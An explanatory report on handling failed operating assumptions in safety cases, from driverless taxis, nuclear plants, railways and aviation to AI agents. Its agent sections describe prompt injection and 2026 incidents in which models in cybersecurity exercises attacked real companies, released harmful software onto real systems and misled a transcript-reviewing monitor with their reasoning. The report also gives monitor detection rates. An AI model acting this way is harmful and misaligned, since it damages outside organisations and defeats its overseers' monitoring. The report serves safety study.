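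The form of the alert depends on the recipient's role. A driver with 10 seconds to take control cannot study a paragraph, so the alert should begin with a sound or vibration and a single instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to sound or vibration than to a purely visual request in the few experiments that compared them. A remote assistant needs a specific question, the relevant images and a deadline. A fleet manager has time to read the full record.

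### Who should act first

The argument for asking a person before acting is strongest when the system may have misjudged the situation. The Cruise car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath did so because its software had misjudged the collision. People can also recognise dangers that the listed assumptions don't cover, and they can overrule a false alarm before it triggers a harmful automatic response, such as the display reset on American Airlines flight 903.

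The main argument for acting automatically is that people may not respond in time. In the Tempe crash, 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognised the emergency, less than half the average takeover time. In 2016, Auto GCAS saved the unconscious student pilot after cockpit warnings and radio calls had failed. People also get less practice at taking over as automation improves. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, which suggests that practice matters.

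The system can ask a person before acting only if there is time to detect the violation and get a response before the system leaves the safe set. Engineers should plan for a response time that nearly everyone achieves, not the average, and include any wait in a queue. If there isn't enough time, the system has to act before anyone answers.

A mild automatic action can often give a person time to decide what to do next. A car that slows down when its detector no longer has daylight needs less distance to stop, so the driver has longer to respond. If the alarm was false, the driver can speed up again and has lost only a few seconds. This works best for actions that are easy to undo. Shutting down a chemical reactor may halt production for days and create new dangers, so engineers have more reason to require an operator's approval first, provided the delay is safe.

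## From the assurance case to design tactics and operating procedures

Engineers and managers have to prepare the response to a failed assumption in advance, whether the machine or a person acts first. Engineers build the machine's part into the design, and managers write the people's part into operating procedures. Engineers and soldiers both talk about "tactics" for this, but in different senses. A software architect's safety tactic is a reusable design decision that avoids, detects, contains or recovers from an unsafe state, while a soldier's tactic is a way of using forces against an opponent.

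### Safety tactics in software

Weihang Wu and Tim Kelly published an early catalogue of safety tactics for software architects in 2004, and the textbook *Software Architecture in Practice*, by Len Bass, Paul Clements and Rick Kazman, contains a later one. Five kinds of tactic matter most for operating assumptions.

| Safety tactic | What it does | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Condition monitoring | Checks a condition that the design relies on | A light meter checks for daylight |
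| Comparison | Checks whether outputs that should agree do agree | The camera and the radar report different obstacles |
| Degradation | Keeps essential functions and limits the rest | The car continues at 30 km/h |
| Interlock | Blocks an action until a condition holds | The car cannot set off with a door open |
| Recovery | Returns the system to a state known to be good | The car reloads the last approved software |

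Bass and colleagues treat checks on design assumptions as part of condition monitoring, and recommend keeping the monitor simple so that it adds few errors. They use "interlock" to cover software that stops events from happening in the wrong order, as well as hardware.

Tactics also change how much the assurance case has to prove about a learned component. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the British defence ministry's laboratory, gives the example of a simple monitor that replaces a failed output with a default value, which may be just good enough for a vehicle to stop safely. As with a backup controller, engineers then need less confidence in the AI component. They still need some, because a system that spends most of its time stopped is of little use.

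Dstl also describes comparing several algorithms that do the same job, as aircraft flight controls do with conventional software. This works less well if the algorithms are neural networks trained on the same images, because they may all miss the same pedestrian. The comparison then relies on a further assumption, that the networks make different mistakes.

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

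Armed forces write down how they fight as "tactics, techniques and procedures". In American doctrine, tactics are the arrangement and use of forces in relation to each other, techniques are flexible ways of doing a task, and procedures are standard, detailed steps. For example, sending drones ahead of a convoy to look for ambushes is a tactic. Flying them in a zigzag is a technique, and the checklist for landing one that has lost its radio link is a procedure.

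One failed assumption can affect all three. If the drones' detector works only in daylight, a convoy that travels at night needs a different checklist and may have to send soldiers ahead instead of drones.

A safety tactic is part of the product, so engineers can change it only by releasing a new version, whereas a commander or depot manager can change a procedure in an afternoon. This makes procedures a convenient first response to a newly discovered problem, but also easy to forget once the problem has changed.

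### One assumption from claim to deadline

The table follows a single assumption about a driverless taxi from the safety case to the depot. The figures are invented.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operating assumption | The camera points within 0.5 degrees of its calibrated direction |
| Claim it supports | The detector misses no more pedestrians than its safety requirement allows |
| Monitor | Software compares the positions of fixed objects in the camera and lidar data |
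| Trigger | An estimated error above 0.3 degrees, or no valid estimate for ten minutes |
| Safety tactics | Degradation: the car slows to 30 km/h. Interlock: it cannot start another trip |
| Operating procedure | A technician recalibrates the camera, checks it against a target board and signs the record |
| Person responsible | The depot's maintenance manager |
| Deadline | Slow down at once, finish or end the trip within 15 minutes, and recalibrate within 24 hours or withdraw the car |

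An error of 0.5 degrees shifts the apparent position of a pedestrian 50 metres away by 44 centimetres, which could make someone in the car's path appear to be outside it. The trigger is set below the limit to allow for measurement error and further drift. It also fires when the monitor has no valid estimate, so an "unknown" verdict does not count as evidence that the error is within the limit.

The safety tactics and the procedure are both needed. The tactics slow the car down until a technician is free, but without the procedure it might drive slowly for weeks because nobody had the job of fixing it. The maintenance manager also needs the authority to keep a car off the road when the company is short of cars, or the deadline will slip on the busiest days.

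### Limiting conditions in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have the most developed system for turning assumptions into required actions. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, section 50.36 of the federal rules on nuclear plants, requires every operating licence to include specifications derived from the plant's safety analysis. These include limiting conditions for operation, which are the lowest levels of equipment function or performance needed for safe operation. If a reactor does not meet one, its operators must shut it down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit.

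A US nuclear plant's limiting conditions must cover, among other things, any variable, design feature or restriction that certain accident analyses take as their starting point. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that if the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that pressure becomes the operating limit.

The real entry in NRC's *AC Sources*, part of a template for Westinghouse reactors, shows how this works. The assumption is that the plant will have electricity for its safety systems in an accident. The plant therefore needs two separate connections to the grid and two diesel generators. Unless a plant sets its own schedule, operators check the grid connections every 7 days and start each generator every 31 days. If one generator is out of order, they must take these steps:

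1. Check the grid connections within 1 hour, and again every 8 hours.
2. Look for safety equipment that has lost both its backup power and its twin. If, for example, one pump relies on the failed generator and the duplicate pump is broken, they have 4 hours before they must treat both pumps as out of service.
3. Within 24 hours, establish that the other generator does not have the same fault, or test it.
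4. Repair the failed generator within 72 hours.
5. If they miss any of these deadlines, shut the reactor down within 6 hours and bring it to a cooler shutdown state within 12.

The test is the monitor, the failed generator is the violation, and each action has its own deadline. Some figures vary by plant, and a plant with a suitable risk programme may calculate a different repair time. The third step would be just as useful for a fleet of AI systems. If one car's camera drifts because its bracket is coming loose, the operator should check the same bracket on the other cars.

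The time allowed for repair falls as the plant loses more of its protection. Operators have 24 hours if both grid connections fail, 12 if one connection and one generator fail, and 2 if both generators fail. If three of the four sources fail, operators must immediately follow the plant's general shutdown rule.

The NRC publishes its reasons alongside the specifications. NRC's *AC Sources* (2001), which covers the matching entry for Babcock & Wilcox reactors, explains that the remaining sources can still power the safety systems, that 72 hours is a reasonable time for repairs, and that an accident in that period is unlikely. The plant knowingly runs for up to three days with less protection against a further failure. That might be acceptable because the period is so short. If an accident requiring the generator happened once in 1,000 years, for example, the chance of one in any given 72 hours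 would be about 1 in 120,000.

The same document describes a loophole in separate deadlines. A generator could fail, a grid connection could fail just before the generator was repaired, and then the generator could fail again. If each failure started a new 72-hour deadline, the plant could run for nine days without meeting the full condition. The 2001 text closed the loophole with an overall limit of six days, but the newer Westinghouse entry does not include one. A taxi operator that starts a new 24-hour clock for every camera fault would have the same problem.

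Operators cannot give themselves more time. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* sets out how the regulator's staff assess the risk when a plant asks to keep running with a limiting condition unmet. The rules are stricter for safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that contain radioactivity. A reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down and may not restart until the NRC agrees.

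A newer federal rule, eCFR's *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, keeps limiting conditions and adds a requirement that the plant identify who has the authority to change its configuration. It also requires that every part of the organisation affected by a change be told of it and approve it.

AI developers could copy the format of these entries more easily than the 72-hour limit. Nuclear engineers can justify running a plant that long with one failed generator because they know what the other can do. There is no comparable reason to let a pedestrian detector run for three days in conditions that its developers never tested, because nobody knows how well it works there.

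### Conditions handed to railway operators

Nuclear plants write their specifications for their own use, but railway suppliers sell signalling equipment to customers whose tracks and staff they may never see, so they have to tell those customers what they have assumed. Railway engineers call these assumptions safety-related application conditions. They must hold wherever the equipment is used for its safety case to apply there.

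An axle counter, for example, counts the wheels entering and leaving a section of track and reports the section as clear when the numbers match. After a miscount, someone has to reset it to zero. If a train is still in the section, the reset makes the occupied section look clear. The supplier cannot prevent this by improving the counter alone, so its safety case may require the railway to confirm that the section is empty before a reset. The railway then turns that condition into a rule for its signallers.

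The company that builds a signalling system around the axle counter must either show that its design meets each of these conditions or pass the condition on to the next safety case. Any conditions still open after the last safety case go to the railway's operators and maintenance staff. The 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the European standard for electronic signalling, has one clause on managing these conditions and another on dependencies between safety cases. According to BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British edition, the 2018 version remains available until 31 May 2029, so suppliers and railways may work from different editions until then.

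This method makes it clear who has taken on each assumption, but not whether they can act on it. A signaller knows what to check when the condition is "Confirm that the section is empty", but "Ensure adequate maintenance" makes the railway responsible without specifying a test. A good condition therefore needs the same entries as the camera example, including a trigger and a deadline. Developers who build products on somebody else's general-purpose AI model face a similar problem with the provider's conditions of use.

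### What may be broken at departure

Airlines use a minimum equipment list to decide whether an aircraft with a known fault may fly. The list states what may be out of order at departure and on what terms. The regulator approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own version, which may be stricter but not more lenient. In the United States, most entries give the airline 3, 10 or 120 days to make the repair, and some set their own limit. Many entries also require the crew or the mechanics to follow a special procedure.

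The terms often replace the failed assumption with another that somebody can check. Pilots normally rely on weather radar to avoid storms. If the radar isn't working, American airline rules still allow a flight to leave at night or under instrument rules, but only if weather reports give no reason to expect thunderstorms, or other dangerous weather that radar could detect, along the route. The flight then relies on the route being clear of such weather instead of on the pilots' ability to detect it.

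The list applies before take-off. If the radar fails in flight, the crew follow the procedures in the flight manual instead, because they cannot wait for a repair. A driverless taxi also needs separate rules for before and during a trip. If a camera is drifting, the taxi should stay in the depot, but if it is already on a motorway, it might only need to slow down.

Anything needed for airworthiness that is not on the list must work. This default is much safer than the usual one for AI monitors, which is to leave unlisted assumptions unchecked. It is also harder to apply to AI, because an aircraft has a known set of parts, while nobody has a complete list of the conditions a neural network depends on.

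Lists of this kind are weakest when several faults combine. For example, in 2005, separate checks of two faulty fuel computers on an Airbus A340 did not reveal that together they could leave the engines without fuel.

### Safe to operate and operated safely

British forces separate responsibility for the safety of equipment from responsibility for its safe use. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes this division in the Royal Navy. Equipment authorities use a safety case to show that a machine is safe to operate, while training authorities and commanding officers make sure that people operate it safely. British road rules similarly use a test certificate for the car and a licence for the driver.

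Senior people known as duty holders accept the remaining risk, and the greater the risk to life, the more senior the duty holder must be. The ministry set up this structure after the 2009 report on the loss of the Nimrod. Forces sometimes break a safety rule for military advantage, and this structure sets out who may make that decision. A commanding officer can accept minor risks but must refer major ones to someone more senior. In an emergency, the officer may act without permission but is then accountable for the result.

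An AI system that makes its own decisions does not fit neatly into either half. Training authorities know how to train people but not how to validate training data, and equipment authorities cannot assess a learned model with their usual software standards. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely". A system would start with interim accreditation for a particular environment and earn full accreditation through a long record of good performance. Accreditation could be withdrawn at any time, which would give a monitor's findings a formal consequence.

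They also argue for treating autonomy as an adjustable setting. A monitor's output could then determine how much the system may do alone. For example, an uncrewed boat might hunt for mines with sonar and a learned classifier that its developers tested over sand. While the monitor detects a sandy seabed, the boat may classify objects by itself. If the monitor's output is "unknown", a sailor reviews every object. Over rock, the boat may still record sonar images, but nobody may declare the channel clear based on its results.

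In this example, the rule has to govern what the commander may conclude from the search as well as what the boat may do. Stopping the boat would not be a sufficient fallback, because the danger is to the ships that follow.

Such a rule works only if the design provides the lower settings. Spayne and colleagues interviewed people who described developers of autonomous ships and cars leaving out the controls a person would need to take over. Some developers had to add the controls later, and others abandoned their trials.

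Armed forces also have to expect an enemy to exploit the fallback. Dstl warns that an opponent could easily manipulate a system that always gives way to others and stop it from doing its job. Similarly, if a monitor withdraws a system whenever its satellite signal becomes unreliable, an enemy could remove the system from the battle by jamming the signal. A commander may therefore need the authority to overrule the monitor. The procedure should record the override as an accepted risk, with a named person, a reason and an end time, rather than as a monitor error.

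### Defence rules on AI assurance

The British and American rules require this kind of control but do not specify it in detail. The Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers AI throughout its life and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for it.

In the United States, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. If the system's operating state changes after testing, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. The directive also tells the armed services to periodically review their training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures,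 so that operators understand what the system can and cannot do. It therefore uses both kinds of response, a limit built into the weapon and a duty on the people who use it.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal by staff of the US Defense Department and two research organisations. It adds a phase for maintaining assurance after a system enters service. Under the framework, assurance lasts only while the system stays within its scope, remains effective and presents acceptable risks. The system's developers must plan in advance how to monitor it, handle incidents and control changes. They must reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies a possible risk they had not anticipated.

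There is little published evidence for any of this. Kapusta and colleagues set no limits on performance or risk, assign no roles, and say that practical use will need more detail. When Spayne and colleagues published their model, they were still testing it through interviews, not with a system in service. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, place methods of monitoring systems in the field under "sustainment", the last stage of a system's life. They classify techniques but do not measure what happens when units use them. The public documents show what a defence procedure should contain, but not whether a monitor's verdict has ever changed what a unit did or whether such a change made anyone safer.

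### After the trigger

The immediate response makes the system safer for the moment. Somebody then has to assess what the violation means for the rest of the safety case, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call an impact assessment. This requires an organisation responsible for collecting the monitoring data. Such an arrangement is difficult when many parties hold the data. For cars, these include manufacturers, fleet owners, independent garages and private owners in several countries. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also expect the organisation to review every monitor regularly, including those that have never fired.

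Suppose the trigger is the one for missed pedestrians across a fleet, which fires when the rate is 10% above the rate in tests. At least four explanations are possible:

- The original tests or design evidence were wrong.
- The cars are driving in conditions that the developers did not expect.
- One of the systems that contribute to detection is performing badly.
- The engineers set the trigger incorrectly, so it is a false alarm.

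Each explanation undermines a different part of the argument, so the assessors have to follow every branch that refers to the trigger. They also have to check higher-level claims, because a claim about collisions may depend on the detector. A camera problem can affect several branches, since other systems may use the same images.

The assessors then have to find out how far the problem extends. Suppose the tests predicted 2 misses per 1,000 miles, and the fleet has 460 misses in 200,000 miles, 15% more than the expected 400. Analyzing the data separately for each of the two cities where the cars drive makes the extent of the problem clearer.

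| City | Miles | Expected misses | Actual misses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150,000 | 300 | 303 | +1% |
| Second | 50,000 | 100 | 157 | +57% |
| Both | 200,000 | 400 | 460 | +15% |

Nearly all the extra misses come from the second city. Slowing the whole fleet would inconvenience passengers in the first city for no benefit, and might still leave the cars too dangerous in the second. But assessors who divide the data in enough ways will find some group that looks bad by chance, so they should confirm the pattern with new data while the restriction is in force.

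### Rebuttals and restrictions

A violation does not always require a change. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow the operator to answer it with a rebuttal, an argument that the system is still acceptably safe. For example, radar may be detecting the pedestrians the camera misses, or the misses may all come from one unusual event that is unlikely to recur. The operator adds the rebuttal to the safety case, next to the challenge it answers.

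A company can also easily use a rebuttal to convince itself that it need not fix an expensive problem. One safeguard is to treat every rebuttal as a new assumption. If the cars are safe because the radar compensates for the camera, the assurance case now depends more on the radar, which needs its own monitor and trigger. If the misses came from a freak snowstorm, the operator should state how many more such storms would show that they are not freak events. Someone who does not lose money when the cars stop should approve the rebuttal.

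If there is no convincing rebuttal, the operator has to act. It may keep the cars out of certain places or reduce their speed while engineers investigate, or, at the extreme, take the whole fleet off the road. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend revising the safety case for this interim period and stating the restriction in its top-level claim, so that "the car is safe" becomes "the car is safe below 50 km/h and outside the second city". The team revises the safety case again after the repair.

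Grounding is right when no restriction would stop the system from relying on the violated assumption. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how hard this can be to recognise. A single faulty sensor could cause a flight control function to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. After a crash in Indonesia in October 2018, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual, and the aircraft kept flying. A second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet after the second.

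The new instructions still assumed that pilots would recognise the fault in time, which the first crash had called into question. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that the faulty sensor would set off, and those alarms made the problem harder to identify. By the time the American regulator let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and to limit how often and how far it could push the nose down. These changes replaced reliance on a procedure with a safety tactic, although pilots also received new training.

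A useful test for an interim procedure is whether it would still work if the violated assumption were completely false. For example, telling drivers to watch the road more carefully fails this test if the evidence shows they have stopped watching.

### When a procedure outlives its assumption

Procedures can also become unsafe without any change in the machine. People follow a rule because it is in the manual and may not know which assumption it protects. If that assumption changes, they can follow the rule exactly and still be unsafe.

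The nuclear industry calls this a nonconservative technical specification. The American regulator endorsed an industry guide to handling such specifications, Nuclear Energy Institute's *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2020), in NRC's *Licensee Actions to Address Nonconservative Technical Specifications* (2020). The guide gives the example of a mistake in calculating how much fuel a diesel generator burns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a generator must be able to run for seven days and engineers believe it burns 300 gallons an hour. The specification then requires 50,400 gallons. If the generator really burns 330 gallons an hour, that amount would pass every fuel check but last only 6.4 days.

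Under the guide, operators verify that the plant is safe before they correct the paperwork. If necessary, they also impose a stricter limit of their own in the meantime, such as 55,440 gallons in this example. Some plants insert a coloured page in the specifications so that nobody relies on the old figure by mistake. These measures are temporary, and the plant normally has to get its licence amended, although in some cases it can instead revise the safety analysis to match the existing specification. The guide's revision history mentions multiple cases in which plants took too long to make either change.

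A rule violation in the plant and an error in the rule need different repairs. If a tank is below its required level, somebody has to fill it, but if the required level is wrong, filling the tank to that level leaves the danger in place. A monitor that checks only compliance with the written limit will detect the low tank but not the error in the limit.

Growth can make a procedure obsolete too. Waymo's confirmation requests at dark traffic lights, for example, worked only while few cars asked at once.

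The opposite error is to keep a rule that has become stricter than necessary. If a new detector works well at dusk but the manual still requires staff to recall every car at sunset, they will learn that some of its rules are unnecessary and may begin to ignore others that still matter. The nuclear guide nevertheless requires operators to comply with an overcautious specification until the regulator approves a change, because an operator that believes a rule is too strict may be wrong about the reason for it.

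Recording the reason makes both errors easier to find. Section 50.36 requires applicants to submit a summary of the reasons for every specification except the administrative ones. An AI operator could go further by labeling every procedure with the identifier of the assumption it protects, as Abeywickrama and colleagues link monitors to goals in the safety case. When engineers want to replace a camera or retrain a detector, they could then list the affected procedures and hold the change until the person responsible for each procedure has reviewed it.

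## Assumptions about AI agents that act through software

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools. A refund agent, for example, might read a customer's email, look up the order in a database and send the money, choosing each step after seeing the result of the previous one. An agent's assurance case depends on operating assumptions, as a car's does, but they concern network connections, permissions and stored data instead of rain and camera lenses.

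### What changes when the system is an agent

Borg and colleagues needed only a short list of roads, speeds and weather to describe the conditions in which their simulated braking system may operate. Nobody can write such a list for an office agent, because it has to read emails, web pages and files that other people write. Correct behaviour is just as hard to define. A requirement such as "escalate difficult cases appropriately" doesn't specify which cases are difficult, so engineers can't test it the way they can test "miss at most 7% of pedestrians".

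Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers and listed both problems among five ways in which agents break the assumptions of ordinary software testing. An agent may also take different steps each time it starts from the same point. Failures often come from the way the model, its memory and its tools work together, so tests of the separate parts miss them. An agent's behaviour can also drift after testing, as its memory fills up and people change its workflow. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with how long test results stay valid, compared with 105 on how agents behave in evaluations.

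Some of an agent's actions are also permanent. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, sorts actions into four classes. The examples here are invented.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| No outside effect | Drafting a letter |
| Automatically reversible | Editing a file that has saved versions |
| Reversible with effort or compensation | Refunding the wrong customer |
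| Irreversible | Sending confidential records to a stranger |

An organisation can require human approval for actions in a chosen class and above. It needs to decide this in advance, because an agent can send a thousand emails before anyone reads the first alert.

Agents have one advantage over vehicles in that software can usually hold a proposed action, such as a refund, until a check finishes. Holding the next action often leaves the system in a safe state, unless the agent is halfway through a job such as moving a database. It is harder to judge whether the action is acceptable.

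### Which assumptions software can check

The table lists typical assumptions in an agent's assurance case, roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Assumption | What could make it false | Check | Limit of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model version is the one evaluated | The provider updates the model | Compare a digital fingerprint of the model file | The operator needs access to the file |
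| Permissions are as configured | Somebody grants extra access and forgets to remove it | Compare actual permissions with the approved list, and attempt a forbidden action | Covers only the actions tried |
| The environment is isolated | A wrong setting leaves a connection open | Try to reach outside addresses before each run, and record traffic during it | Covers only known routes |
| The memory is untampered | An outsider changes stored notes | Compare fingerprints of the notes | Misses a falsehood that the agent stored itself |
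| The inputs are untampered | A web page contains planted instructions | Verify the source, and scan the text | A genuine source can send harmful text |
| Behaviour in tests resembles behaviour in use | The model responds differently to tests | No direct check | Stays "unknown" |

Ordinary software can test the first three assumptions. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao attaches each safety claim to a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes whenever the file does. If the hash of the running model differs from the one in the safety case, the test results are for a different model. But a customer who uses a model over the internet cannot calculate its hash and has to trust the provider's version label.

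Memory and inputs are harder to monitor because the danger may lie in the meaning of the text. In an attack known as prompt injection, a real customer can send an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to forward other customers' records. A digital signature would confirm who sent the email but would not reveal the instructions. Detecting them requires interpreting language, usually with another learned model that may make the same mistake.

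### Four incidents in 2026

The isolation assumption is among the easiest to check, yet it failed in all four incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed between July and September 2026. In each incident, a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the incidents. The company later found the fourth, which dates from January 2026.

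The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all the exercises. The model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and neither company knew.

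| Model | What happened | How the model treated signs that its surroundings were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | It recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems | Its reasoning kept returning to the conclusion that everything was simulated |
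| Internal research model | It attacked an unrelated company | It first concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then recognised the target as real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic made only a preliminary assessment |

The software from Mythos 5 was publicly available for less than an hour. Removing it prevented further installations but could not undo what had already happened on the 15 systems.

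A simple program could have revealed the false assumption by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before the exercise began. Anthropic also lists live log monitoring and more thorough review of the transcripts (the records of what each model did) as measures that could have helped. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so even an hourly check of network traffic could have exposed the connection long before the run ended.

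Instead, the discovery began on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts two days later and identified three incidents the next day. By the end of July, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In OpenAI's case, a connection test before the run would have found no open connection, so only monitoring during the run could have detected the escape.

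Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The assumption that these were the only such runs was also false. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. They included the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found no further cases of similar severity.

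### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused the outside exercises and changed the rules for running them. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its partners must now verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent that cannot finish a task by permitted means often looks for other ways.

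Prompts must now state which systems and actions are within the exercise, and phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" and somebody leaves a connection open, the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still apply.

For its own evaluations, Anthropic added a monitor that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that such monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the recorded incidents. This is useful evidence, but the company built the monitors after those incidents, so their performance on unfamiliar failures is less certain.

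It tested two other monitors. One checks each action in its coding tool before the action runs. The other reviews transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live check of actions | Blocks 66% | Blocks 7% | Blocks 55% |
| Later review, including the model's reasoning | Flags about 1% | Flags the incident | Flags about 50% |

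The live check blocked few of the research model's actions, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the check's instructions said to allow. The later review missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated in its written reasoning, and the reviewing model accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%.

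Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem, since the review caught the research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it caused. An operator could review each transcript both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raised an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

### One supplier's error or a fault in the models

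The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents show a problem with a supplier, not four independent model failures. It is right about their shared cause, so the incidents should not count as four separate pieces of evidence about isolation.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, it generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model stopped partly by luck, since it did so in only about 5.5% of reruns from the same point.

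A separate incident is stronger evidence against blaming the supplier alone. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so nobody had wrongly assumed that the environment was isolated, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

### Why tests may not predict use

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how severe this behaviour could be. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It later built a simulated exercise of this kind and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer.

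In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. The results are therefore evidence of how these models act when they conclude that nothing real is at stake, but much weaker evidence of how they would act if they concluded that real people could be harmed.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Let s be the share of runs in which a model treats its surroundings as a test, h_test its rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and h_real its rate in the others. The overall rate is

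h = s × h_test + (1 − s) × h_real

As models get better at recognising tests, s approaches 1 in testing, so the results contain almost no information about h_real. Suppose a model treats 190 of 200 test runs as tests and does no harm in the other 10. At 95% confidence, h_real could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 harmless runs that the model treats as real, so about 6,000 runs in all.

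The direction of the error is also uncertain. Anthropic warns that models may recognise an evaluation and behave better because of it, making the results too favourable. In the 2026 incidents, models treated real systems as part of a test and behaved worse. An operator can compare the tasks, tools and length of runs in testing with those in use, and a large difference would undermine the assumption. But a close match would not show that the model behaves the same way in both.

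### Keeping the evidence current

Good test results apply only while the agent and its surroundings stay sufficiently similar to what the developers tested. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes runtime assurance a principle for managing agents. The principle requires an agent's accumulated state and actions to keep satisfying the properties that its developers validated, even as its inputs and environment change.

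The report gives each party different responsibilities. Developers should check new information before an agent stores it in long-term memory, and save earlier versions of the memory so operators can restore them. The organisations that deploy agents should keep sessions separate and set the thresholds for intervening. Cloud providers should clear each session's data when it ends. Whoever monitors the agent should do so independently, without relying on the agent's account of its actions. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's account misled the reviewing model, which supports this last recommendation.

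Looking for drift, however, would not have prevented the 2026 incidents. The connection was open from the start, so comparing the agent with its initial state would have shown no change. Operators also need to check that the initial state matches the assurance case.

Srivastava proposes a way to decide which evidence is still valid after a change. An Evidence Validity Register records the exact configuration behind each test result, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and memory. Each record also lists an owner, a review date and the components the result depends on. The effect of a change depends on its size and the importance of the changed component.

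| Size of the change | If the result depends critically on the component | If the component is relevant | If the component is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | A person confirms the result | Keep the result | Keep the result |
| Minor | Repeat the test | A person confirms the result | Keep the result |
| Major | Discard the result | Repeat the test | A person confirms the result |

Suppose a company replaces the model in its refund agent. A test of how the model handles deceptive emails depends on the model, so its result is no longer valid evidence for the claim it supported. A test showing that the payment server rejects refunds over $500 does not depend on the model, so its result is still valid. The company can repeat only the affected tests.

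The register responds only to changes that somebody reports or a monitor detects, so it could not have revealed the open internet connection by itself. It also has no rule for many small changes that add up to a large one. Srivastava says nobody has tested the register in practice and recommends that organisations set their own limit on accumulated changes.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI creates a similar duty for companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, those EU law classes as posing systemic risk. A company must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable and naming the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, for example because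 of a serious incident or because the model has been given new tools.

This duty requires companies to write down some of their operating assumptions, but it works too slowly to stop an agent mid-task. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and for seven months after the January incident, Anthropic did not know it had anything to reconsider.

### Safe use of AI or safe AI

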